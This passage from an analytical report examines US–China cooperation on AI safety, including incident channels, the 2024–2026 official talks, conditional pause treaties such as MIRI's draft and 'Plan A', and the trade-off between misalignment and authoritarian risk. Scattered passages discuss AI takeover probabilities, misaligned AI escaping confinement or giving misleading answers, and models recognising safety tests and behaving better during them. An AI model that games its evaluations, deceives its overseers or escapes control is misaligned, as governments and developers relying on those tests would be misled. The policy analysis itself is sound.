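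Later attempts to share such technology were harder. After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons. American officials hesitated to share their best locks because they might reveal secrets about American warheads, and Pakistani officials suspected the equipment would contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. An AI company might have the same two worries about exchanging safety software with a Chinese competitor.

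The nuclear comparison fits AI poorly in other ways. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but many methods for controlling AI also make it more useful. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and knew when one was missing, whereas private companies run most frontier AI, and Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident that a company has hidden from it. The two governments have also not yet agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident, though everyone knew what a nuclear accident was, and a swarm of AI agents could do its damage while officials were still discussing whether the incident was serious.

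### What each kind of cooperation gives away

Possible forms of cooperation differ mainly in how much they reveal. The table runs roughly from the least revealing to the most.

| What the rivals share | What the recipient learns | How it could misuse this |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | That a system failed, and roughly how | Exploit the weakness or embarrass the sender |
| Warnings about terrorists and criminals | Which dangerous uses the sender has noticed | Work out what the sender's spies can see |
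| Protocols for checking agreements | Little while experts design them, much more once inspections begin | Spy, or find ways to cheat |
| Evaluation methods | How the sender tests for dangerous abilities | Train models to pass the tests, or pursue those abilities |
| Alignment research | How the sender trains and controls its models | Build more capable models |

Incident alerts are valuable because an accident can look like a deliberate attack. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese power company, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked unrelated systems, the Chinese government might reasonably assume that the US government had ordered it. A quick alert that the agents were out of control, with details that helped Chinese engineers block them, could prevent retaliation. It would embarrass the company somewhat but reveal little to China about how to build a better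 model.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government wants a terrorist group to make a pathogen with AI, so limits on misuse by such groups look like the easiest subject for agreement. But users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so a serious limit would restrict those models, and China leads in that part of the AI business. American officials also do not clearly distinguish criminals from the Chinese state. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

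Rivals can share their methods for evaluating models while keeping the test questions secret. All testers need to know how many attempts to give a model and whether to switch off its safeguards first, and publishing guidance on this is fairly harmless. Publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is riskier, because the test may amount to a list of the hardest steps.

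Two countries are more likely to trust verification tools that they have built and examined together. An inspector's device is useless if the inspected country believes it is for spying. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out ways of checking compliance with a treaty signed in 1974. The treaty came into force in 1990.

American and Chinese scientists already do a good deal of AI research together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which kinds of safety research they could share at acceptable risk. The paper considers four risks: cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. It concludes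 that research on verification and work on shared protocols, meaning agreed procedures for handling AI safely, may be suitable for cooperation.

That conclusion is convincing as a ranking of risks. Experts can design a device that records how chips are used, or agree on steps for containing a runaway system, without showing one another a frontier model. But the least risky knowledge to share may also do the least to prevent a catastrophe. If the main danger is that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals, a shared procedure for reporting accidents will not remove it. Alignment research could help more with that problem, but it is also the riskiest to share.

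### The scientists' dialogues

Scientists can often discuss a danger before their governments are ready to. American and Soviet physicists did so at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. The closest equivalent in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

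The group first met in Britain in October 2023. At its second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, it proposed red lines for AI systems, which should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, gain power improperly, help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about any of this. In Venice that September, the scientists asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and asked developers to show that their systems would stay within the red lines. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

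These statements show that eminent people in both countries can agree on specific dangers, which makes it harder to dismiss the fear of losing control of AI as a Western preoccupation or a trick to hold China back. The statements do not bind anyone who builds AI. The rule about self-improvement is already getting harder to keep as AI does more AI research. Companies could answer that people still approve the work, but the scientists did not specify how well those people must understand what they are approving.

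The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's Tsinghua University. It sorts safety research into assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling them after release. It also identifies work that competitors have a common interest in sharing. Researchers can use this agenda to avoid duplicating one another's work, but they have not promised to carry it out. It also contains no guidance for governments on which results to withhold.

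玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed a core participant in the unofficial talks, as well as a former OpenAI engineer and the California state senator Jerry McNerney, for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"). It concluded that the prospects for cooperation were better than a few months earlier. McNerney suggested that California could try out cooperation first if Washington moved slowly. A US state could exchange testing methods with Chinese experts, but it could not run a channel for incidents that threaten national security.

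### What the two governments have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. They held no second round while Joe Biden was president, but on 16 November 2024 he and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The two leaders also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

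The nuclear statement declared a principle but included no way to check that either country followed it. It covered only the final decision to launch, leaving both countries free to use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response. A leader who has five minutes to decide and only an AI's analysis to go on may still have little real control. But the statement required neither side to give up anything it wanted, and it showed that the two presidents could agree on a limit to AI while competing over almost everything else.

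Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) says that both presidents wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Bessent said that officials were discussing "guardrails" for AI, according to Daily Pioneer's *Donald Trump claims fantastic trade deals with China during Beijing talks* (2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the summit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, notes some easing of the technology conflict. The United States had relaxed its controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended those on rare earths until November.

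The next step came on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and their teams discussed AI alongside economic matters, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using an existing channel let the officials start quickly, but it also made people whose main job is to bargain over tariffs responsible for talks on AI safety. Either side may therefore be tempted to suspend the AI talks when it wants to apply pressure over trade.

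Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the governments announced two agreements on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which are nearly identical. The countries would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council promised it "in November 2026".

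The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to use the American term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the State Council's wording suggests that China did not feel bound to use it.

These texts commit the governments to talk and to build a channel, but they do not oblige either side to report any particular event. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident, although American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. The two militaries also plan to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That memorandum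 could help if an AI accident looked like an attack.

The governments also want different outcomes from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Two days after the agreement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. The two countries could still warn each other about accidents, but this disagreement would become a serious obstacle if they tried to turn shared standards into rules for everyone.

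At the start of October, the Chinese state-media account expected the November session to cover three subjects. Officials would first need to agree on what makes a risk "major" or a loss of control "serious". They would then decide which incidents a country must report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if it didn't. These reporting rules would make it possible to see whether a government had broken the September agreement. The account also wanted China to participate fully in discussions of AI and more countries to have a voice.

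### Guardrails without a definition

By 10 November, little of this had happened in public. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that the two sides had held technical-level conversations but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on the same day that he expected the dialogue to include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, the governments had still not said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

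Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, by which he seems to have meant AI in general, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). These undefined guardrails commit neither country to anything, but Trump's acceptance of the idea is notable because he had said in September that he was reluctant to add new ones.

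In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Taken literally, the first promise would cover a drone choosing a target, or even a defence system shooting down a missile, while the second might cover only the opening of a large attack. Requiring human involvement is also weaker than the human control that Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024, since an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it is still involved. Neither government has explained how the arrangement will work, a point made in one version of the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

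It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen might count, since the September texts were loosely worded. But on 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session or the opening of the incident channel. Amodei welcomed the channel as a hotline in November, but the public evidence shows only an agreement to create it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

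### When safety research makes AI more capable

Opponents of sharing can point to the history of ChatGPT. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who wanted to teach an AI goals that are hard to write down showed how to train it from people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of the method to turn a language model into an assistant that followed instructions, which helped to set off the present race. If American laboratories shared their latest alignment methods with Chinese ones, China might gain a similar commercial and military benefit.

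Supporters reply that American researchers already publish much of their safety work, so Chinese developers can read it without an agreement. The only relevant downside is the extra help that official cooperation would give them. Governments could also share selectively. A test that detects whether a model is hiding its goals probably helps a competitor less than a method for making the model more obedient, because the test finds a fault without making the model work better.

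This reply is sound for incident alerts, verification research and many evaluation methods, but weaker for the newest alignment research, because nobody can be sure in advance which discoveries will be commercially useful. A country could wait a year before sharing a method, but if AI continues to improve itself quickly, by then the method might no longer work on the systems that most need it.

### Unused methods and empty talks

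A developer that receives a good safety method may not use it, because it takes time or makes the product worse. Even the US Air Force may have done this with the locks on its nuclear missiles. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, said that the air force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at all zeros until 1977 so that the locks would not slow anyone down. The air force denied it. AI companies in a close race are also tempted to skip safety measures, and no government owns their systems and can order them to comply.

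One remedy is to require developers to use the methods. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. The two countries would not need identical laws. Each could require its own companies to run an agreed set of tests and publish the results, and the other could then at least see whether the reports appeared. Companies also have a self-interest in adopting some methods, such as those that prevent their agents from breaking into the company's own computers.

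A more political danger is that governments will talk instead of acting. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Both decisions are compatible with an agreement to exchange views. A government can attend every session, cite the dialogue as evidence that it takes safety seriously, and change nothing about how its companies develop AI.

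Defenders of the talks can answer that the nuclear hotline came before any important limit on nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow agreed to build it in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. The sequence is encouraging, but the missile crisis had frightened both leaders into wanting agreements of all kinds, so the hotline may not have caused the treaty. The AI talks will deserve more confidence if the two sides define an incident, name the officials who will answer the line and hold a drill. All three steps are easy, and governments that will not take them are unlikely to accept more demanding limits.

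### Safer racing may mean more racing

Even perfect cooperation on safety would leave both countries racing. It might also give them more reason to race. Suppose shared methods cut the risk of catastrophe in the assurance game from 15% to 4%. The expected loss from a catastrophe would fall from 3 points to 0.8, and the payoffs would become:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0.2, 3.2 |
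| A races | 3.2, 0.2 | 1.2, 1.2 |

Racing is now better for each country whatever the other does, because winning alone is worth 3.2 and joint restraint is worth 3. Safety cooperation has turned the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the countries were going to race anyway, each is 2.2 points better off than in the original race, which gave them −1 each, but if they were close to agreeing on restraint, they may have lost the 3 points it would have given each of them.

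Since Washington and Beijing have no agreement to slow down, the gain looks more relevant today than the loss. But that calculation holds only if the danger has really fallen. If shared tests led both governments to believe the risk was 4% when it was still 15%, they would race with more confidence and get −1 each. This could easily happen if models recognised the tests and behaved better during them, so the two countries' experts should compare failures as well as methods.

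Safety cooperation could accompany most of the other strategies, so supporters need not present it as a complete strategy. Evaluation methods would help a coalition that was pacing its own companies, and incident alerts would make a false alarm less likely to trigger sabotage under MAIM. The same technical work could also prepare for a halt. Once two rivals have agreed on what counts as a serious loss of control, they have a possible trigger for stopping, even if neither is yet willing to promise to stop.

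## Conditional pauses

If Washington and Beijing agreed on what counts as a serious loss of control, they could also agree to a conditional pause, a promise to stop if one occurred. A government gives up little until the conditions are met, so a conditional pause is attractive to leaders who fear AI but will not stop while a rival continues.

The proposals combine three kinds of condition:

- Reciprocity: we stop if you stop.
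- Danger: we stop when a test or an incident shows that AI has crossed an agreed line.
- Release: we resume when someone has shown that it is safe.

A reciprocal pause addresses the fear of authoritarian dominance because nobody has to stop alone. Making the pause conditional on danger helps people who disagree about the risk reach a bargain. Someone who doubts that AI will ever escape control gives up little by promising to stop if it starts to, but would give up a lot by stopping immediately. How much each side gives up also depends largely on the conditions for ending the pause, which could last two years while safety research is done or may last for decades.

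### Five proposals

Otto Barten, who runs the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) set out fuller terms in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Member states, which would have to include the United States and China, would set a training compute threshold above which developers must accept audits. Government AI safety institutes would test each model above that threshold during training, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure that work on it stopped.

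This treaty is milder than the other proposals because the pause applies only to the model that failed. It relies heavily on testing, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as an immature science. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's score, and nobody can list in advance every ability that might be dangerous.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, does not make its proposed ban conditional on danger. Its tens of thousands of signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists had reached a broad consensus that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The public could therefore keep the ban in place even if every researcher agreed that a method was safe. The one-sentence demand does not specify who would count as a scientist,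 how much dissent a consensus would allow, or whether the Chinese public would have to consent as well as the American public.

A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty for such a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would forbid anyone to train a new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller projects would need no approval. Developers could keep running existing models but could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

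The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as much compute to train. Other treaty proposals set their first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that reflects how little anyone knows about the level of compute at which models become dangerous.

Under MIRI's chip rule, anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep the chips in a monitored data centre. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one, so a cluster small enough to be exempt would be of little use for frontier training.

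The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable. This is probably its least popular term, but the limit on compute would not stay effective without it. Each year, better methods have cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could reach it without asking for permission.

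Countries that refused to join would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They could do the same to a member that cheated, and all members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. MIRI's proposal keeps the threats that MAIM relies on but sets written rules for them.

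MIRI's proposed pause has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build it. They think meeting these conditions could take decades.

In June 2026 Anthropic, which builds frontier AI, warned in *When AI Builds Itself* that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company wanted leading laboratories to slow down or pause so that safety research and institutions could catch up. It argued that one laboratory would achieve much less by stopping alone. Well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions,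 and each would need a way to confirm that the others had. Since Amodei rejected a pause in November, the company's policy for now is to pace AI without pausing it.

The most detailed proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", a fictional history of the next 14 years published in July 2026. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

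Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, describes its steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Companies then train stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. This AI spends years working on alignment in data centres it cannot leave, and the countries go further only when they are very sure of the results.

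| Proposal | Who else must stop | What causes the halt | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | At least the US and China | Safety institutes find a model too dangerous | The institutes accept that the risk has fallen |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not stated | Nothing further, since the ban would start at once | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI's draft | The US and China, then everyone | A training run is too large, or a smaller one looks dangerous | Years of success in alignment, among other things |
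| Anthropic's joint pause | Leading laboratories in several countries | AI is close to building its own successors | Safety research and institutions catch up |
| AI 2040: Plan A | The US and China, then others | AI reaches the current ceiling | Both governments judge a higher ceiling safe |

### Plans A to D

Plan A takes its name from a ranking associated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI that may be misaligned. The ranking sorts strategies by how much political will there is to carry them out. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, describes the four plans as the AI Futures Project uses them:

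- Plan A: the United States, China and others agree to slow AI down, with checks, over about ten years.
- Plan B: the American government takes the danger seriously but has no strong agreement. It builds a lead of at least a year, sabotaging rivals if necessary, and spends the lead on safety research.
- Plan C: governments do little, and a leading company that worries about alignment spends its own lead.
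- Plan D: companies race, the leader is unconcerned, and a handful of its employees work on the danger.

Plan B resembles an entente that slows down near the end, with some of MAIM's sabotage added. Plan C is pacing by one company.

Greenblatt tentatively estimates that the chance of an AI takeover is about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. But Marsh considers Plan A the least likely of the four plans and Plan C or D the most likely. *AI 2040* gives its own plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening, depending on the author, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Friedman objects that *AI 2040* cannot test a policy by simply assuming the political change the policy needs.

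Greenblatt's estimates are only one researcher's judgement, but they help someone who wants a treaty and doubts it will come to decide what to work on. Each percentage point of probability that moves from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points. Suppose Plan D has a 50% chance of happening, and better safety work inside companies would cut the risk under it from 45% to 43%. This would lower the overall risk by one point, as much as making a treaty 2.6 points more likely. Working for the treaty would then make more sense than helping the companies' safety teams only for someone who thinks a campaign could raise the treaty's chances by more than 2.6 points.

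Marsh recommends two projects that are useful under several plans. The first is a registry of advanced chips and their owners, which the United States could begin without China's help by using its intelligence agencies. The second is developing equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Companies could then keep most of their income during a pause and would have less reason to lobby against it. Both projects are easier to start now, before there are many more chips to find and convert.

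Chip export controls are harder to judge because they make racing less attractive to China, which gives it a reason to want a treaty, but more attractive to the United States. The controls may help if Washington is keen on a treaty and Beijing is reluctant, but if Washington is the reluctant one, they may prevent a treaty that Beijing would have signed. Marsh reports that opinions differ within the AI Futures Project.

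### How late would the alarm sound?

A conditional pause needs a danger threshold, someone to measure whether a model has reached it, and a rule for settling disputes. For example, the United States and China could agree to halt frontier training when any model succeeds in half its attempts at software and research tasks that take a skilled person a working month (160 hours).

Each country's safety institute would probably test the models built in that country, because few governments would let foreign officials examine their best models closely. The two institutes would therefore have to accept each other's results.

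Figures Anthropic cited in June imply that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months. Suppose the institutes test every three months and need two months to run and check the tests, and the governments take another month to act. The halt could then come as late as six months after a model crosses the 160-hour threshold. By that time, the best models could handle tasks 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as long, which is about 450 hours. To be sure of stopping by 160 hours, the governments would have to set the trigger at about 57 hours.

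The overshoot is 2^(delay / doubling time). If AI research sped up until capability doubled every two months, the same six-month delay would let models become eight times as capable on this measure. A trigger that looks cautious at today's pace could then come far too late.

Models had reached about 12 hours by June 2026. On the same trend they would reach 57 hours by about March 2027, or sooner if progress has accelerated as much as Amodei thinks. The two governments would have to negotiate very quickly for this trigger to be useful.

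Suppose both institutes test a Chinese model that is already on sale. The American institute reports that the model succeeds in 56% of attempts and the Chinese one reports 44%, so the United States says the trigger has fired and China disagrees. Neither institute has to be cheating. If each used 40 tasks, chance alone would typically move a score by about eight points.

The treaty needs a rule for this. Suppose each institute independently has a 20% chance of missing a real crossing and a 10% chance of reporting a false one.

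| Rule | Chance of missing a real crossing | Chance of a needless halt |
|---|---|---|
| Both institutes must report a crossing | 36% | 1% |
| One report is enough | 4% | 19% |

One report of a crossed threshold should be enough to trigger a halt if missing a real crossing could be catastrophic and a needless halt would delay work by only a few weeks. The halt would have to be short and apply to both countries, so that neither could stop the other without stopping itself. Even then, a government that was behind might raise false alarms to keep the leader from pulling further ahead, so the treaty would need to limit how often each side could trigger a halt.

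Under MIRI's draft treaty, either country's inspectors can refuse to let a monitored training run begin. The head of the treaty's technical body can tighten the treaty's limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. A country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

However, the United States and China must both consent before inspectors can visit a suspicious site on short notice or the treaty's council can find that anyone broke the rules. Either country could therefore block an inquiry into itself. Its rival would have only its own intelligence and the right to take protective action, which is roughly the position of a government under MAIM. This may be unavoidable, since neither country is likely to sign a treaty that lets others overrule it. But it means a danger condition works between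 superpowers only when the evidence is clear enough to embarrass the one that denies it.

### Conditions that nobody has to meet

A company or government can use a reciprocity condition to refuse a pause politely, by saying it would stop if everyone else did, then carrying on and blaming the others. Critics suspected Anthropic of this. It had filed confidentially to go public three days before it published its report, and it released two new frontier models five days after the report. Fudan University describes Anthropic's willingness to join a pause as vague.

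The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a similar weakness. It was completed in 1996 but can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and several never have. A pause that depends on many countries all joining would likewise let any one of them block it.

A conditional offer to pause can still be sincere, and outsiders can judge whether it is by what the company or government does before anyone accepts. The company or government could state exactly which rivals must stop and what proof it would accept, and it could admit inspectors before its rivals do. Anthropic has begun to admit outside evaluators, which counts in its favour, but it has not promised to stop on any particular terms.

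Release conditions can also be too strict, so that development can never resume. A determined minority of scientists could forever block the "broad consensus" that the Statement requires, and companies that expected this would fight the ban from the start. MIRI's draft requires a review conference every three years, but the United States and China would both have to agree to any change. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone will accept the risk of a permanent ban more readily than people who expect it to cure most diseases.

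### Evidence that comes too late

MIRI opposes waiting for proof of danger. A new model's abilities are hard to predict, so the first clear evidence may be a model that is already dangerous. Governments would then have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which is far more intrusive. The draft therefore limits compute, although Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities if anyone could forecast them.

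Barten and his co-authors accept that prevention would be better but doubt that politicians will act on forecasts. They want companies to report harmful incidents, partly because people may support a treaty only after seeing concrete harm. The 2026 incident involving Hugging Face is discouraging evidence, since no government halted anything after it.

Stronger evidence might help, since a high score on a biology exam is easy to dismiss. A model that answers questions well may be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. The researcher Luca Righetti suggests tests whose results nobody could explain away, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a bioweapon. But a good trial takes time, and the doubling example shows how much a delay of a few months can matter. A limit on compute is crude and would stop some harmless projects, yet it seems the better trigger for rivals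 who distrust each other. They can set it before the danger appears, and they will argue less about the size of a training run than about what a model might do.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

Companies could keep building data centres while a treaty held back their software. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this buildup would make the end of a pause more dangerous than its beginning. In *AI 2040*, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make runaway self-improvement about five times faster.

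| Year the treaty collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of runaway self-improvement | Time for what would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | One year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

Banned algorithms would also accumulate during a pause. Under Plan A, companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and the treaty's members decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that cheated could start using all the banned ones at once. Each government would know that its rival could win within days, so each would be tempted to move first.

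Plan A proposes making each country's chips easy for the other to disable. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working without regular permission from the other. If either government cheated, the other would withhold permission and destroy the data centres.

Forethought doubts that a government could detect cheating and respond quickly enough, and doubts even more that it would choose to. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could join the race and keep them. By then the factories and robots that AI had built would also be targets, so attacking would wreck most of both economies. Fear of retaliation, which prevents attacks in nuclear deterrence, would here discourage the attack meant to punish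 cheating. Forethought suggests that a reliable AI system could carry out the threat without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy both economies before any official had looked at the evidence.

Governments could instead freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. But better software would help secret projects, because it is easier to steal than a data centre. A very large model that reasons in readable sentences may also be safer than a smaller, cleverer one whose reasoning nobody can follow. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but reasonably prefers to freeze hardware first, because governments could add chips later and would find it very hard to destroy chips they had already paid for.

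MIRI's draft treaty has a milder form of the same problem. It bans research on better chips and on frontier AI, but it leaves existing chips in use because people want to keep using today's AI. A country that left the treaty could therefore start a large training run quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

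How much this matters depends on how high the risk would be without a pause. If runaway self-improvement were already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it faster could add little to the risk. But if the risk were 10%, partly because a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual, a treaty that collapsed after ten years of building up compute could leave the world worse off than no treaty.

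### A full halt or a managed slowdown

Some people who accept the case for a treaty think Plan A is too complicated. They prefer Plan S, under which nobody trains more capable AI until there is very wide agreement that it is safe. Officials would have one rule to enforce, and any large training run would break it. Under Plan A, they would have to decide repeatedly whether it was safe to raise the ceiling, while companies pressed them to say yes. One bad decision could be fatal. A halt would also break the habit of treating each new model as routine.

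Plan S may also be easier to explain to voters. One contributor to the debate over *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* thought recent political momentum pointed towards a full halt, and called Plan A's transfer of power to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". In *AI 2040*, fully aligned AI takes over matters such as control of nuclear weapons around 2040, although people still run day-to-day policy.

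The main argument for Plan A is that treaties do not last. hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, cites the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after about thirty years. *AI 2040* puts the chance that its proposed agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%, as Friedman reports. If the yearly risk stayed the same, a halt would have a 0.52³, or about 14%, chance of surviving intact for thirty years. If a treaty collapsed after five years, Plan A would at least leave behind five years of safety research by increasingly capable AI, whereas under Plan S researchers would have had extra time but only today's models to help them.

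MIRI doubts that this research would be worth the risk. AI weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve alignment, and AI strong enough to solve it may already be misaligned and give misleading answers. Plan A relies on confining such AI to its data centres while people check its work, and if the AI escaped, the slowdown would have led to the disaster it was meant to prevent.

A full halt is only partly simpler. Unless governments switched off existing models too, inspectors would still have to tell whether a data centre was running an old model or training a new one. If the halt were temporary, someone would eventually have to decide how quickly to resume, a problem Plan S initially avoids. Members of the AI Futures Project have some sympathy for a version that would halt progress for at least three to five years and then move more slowly than Plan A. Halting first would make sense if the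 governments had little experience of working together, because they could build the institutions for a managed slowdown before anyone had to rely on them.

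## Whether misaligned AI or authoritarian dominance is the greater danger

Choosing how fast to develop AI, from an all-out race to a long halt, means trading some risk of losing control of AI against some risk of losing to an authoritarian rival. How much the choice changes the probability of each outcome matters as much as which outcome would be worse, though people usually argue about the latter.

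Suppose racing raises the chance of a misalignment catastrophe by *m* percentage points and lowers the chance of authoritarian dominance by *a* points. Racing is better only when

*a* × loss from dominance > *m* × loss from catastrophe.

Dominance therefore has to be more than *m* ÷ *a* times as bad as catastrophe. That means more than half as bad if *m* is 5 and *a* is 10, and more than twice as bad if *m* is 10 and *a* is 5.

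Two people who agree on how bad a catastrophe and dominance would be can still disagree about racing if they estimate its effects on the two risks differently. Suppose both put the loss from a catastrophe at 100 and the loss from dominance at 60. One thinks racing would lower the chance of dominance by 10 percentage points and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5. By that estimate, racing reduces the expected loss from dominance by 6 and increases the expected loss from catastrophe by 5, so this person should race. The other thinks the two percentages are reversed. The reduction is then 3 and the increase is 10, so this person should slow down.

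If the catastrophe is human extinction, few people would call even a permanent dictatorship twice as bad, and many would call it less bad because its subjects would still be alive. Anyone who considers dictatorship less bad should race only if racing lowers the risk of dominance by more percentage points than it raises the risk of catastrophe. Beijing can apply the same rule to the risk of American dominance, and it may also conclude that it should race.

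### Where the two numbers come from

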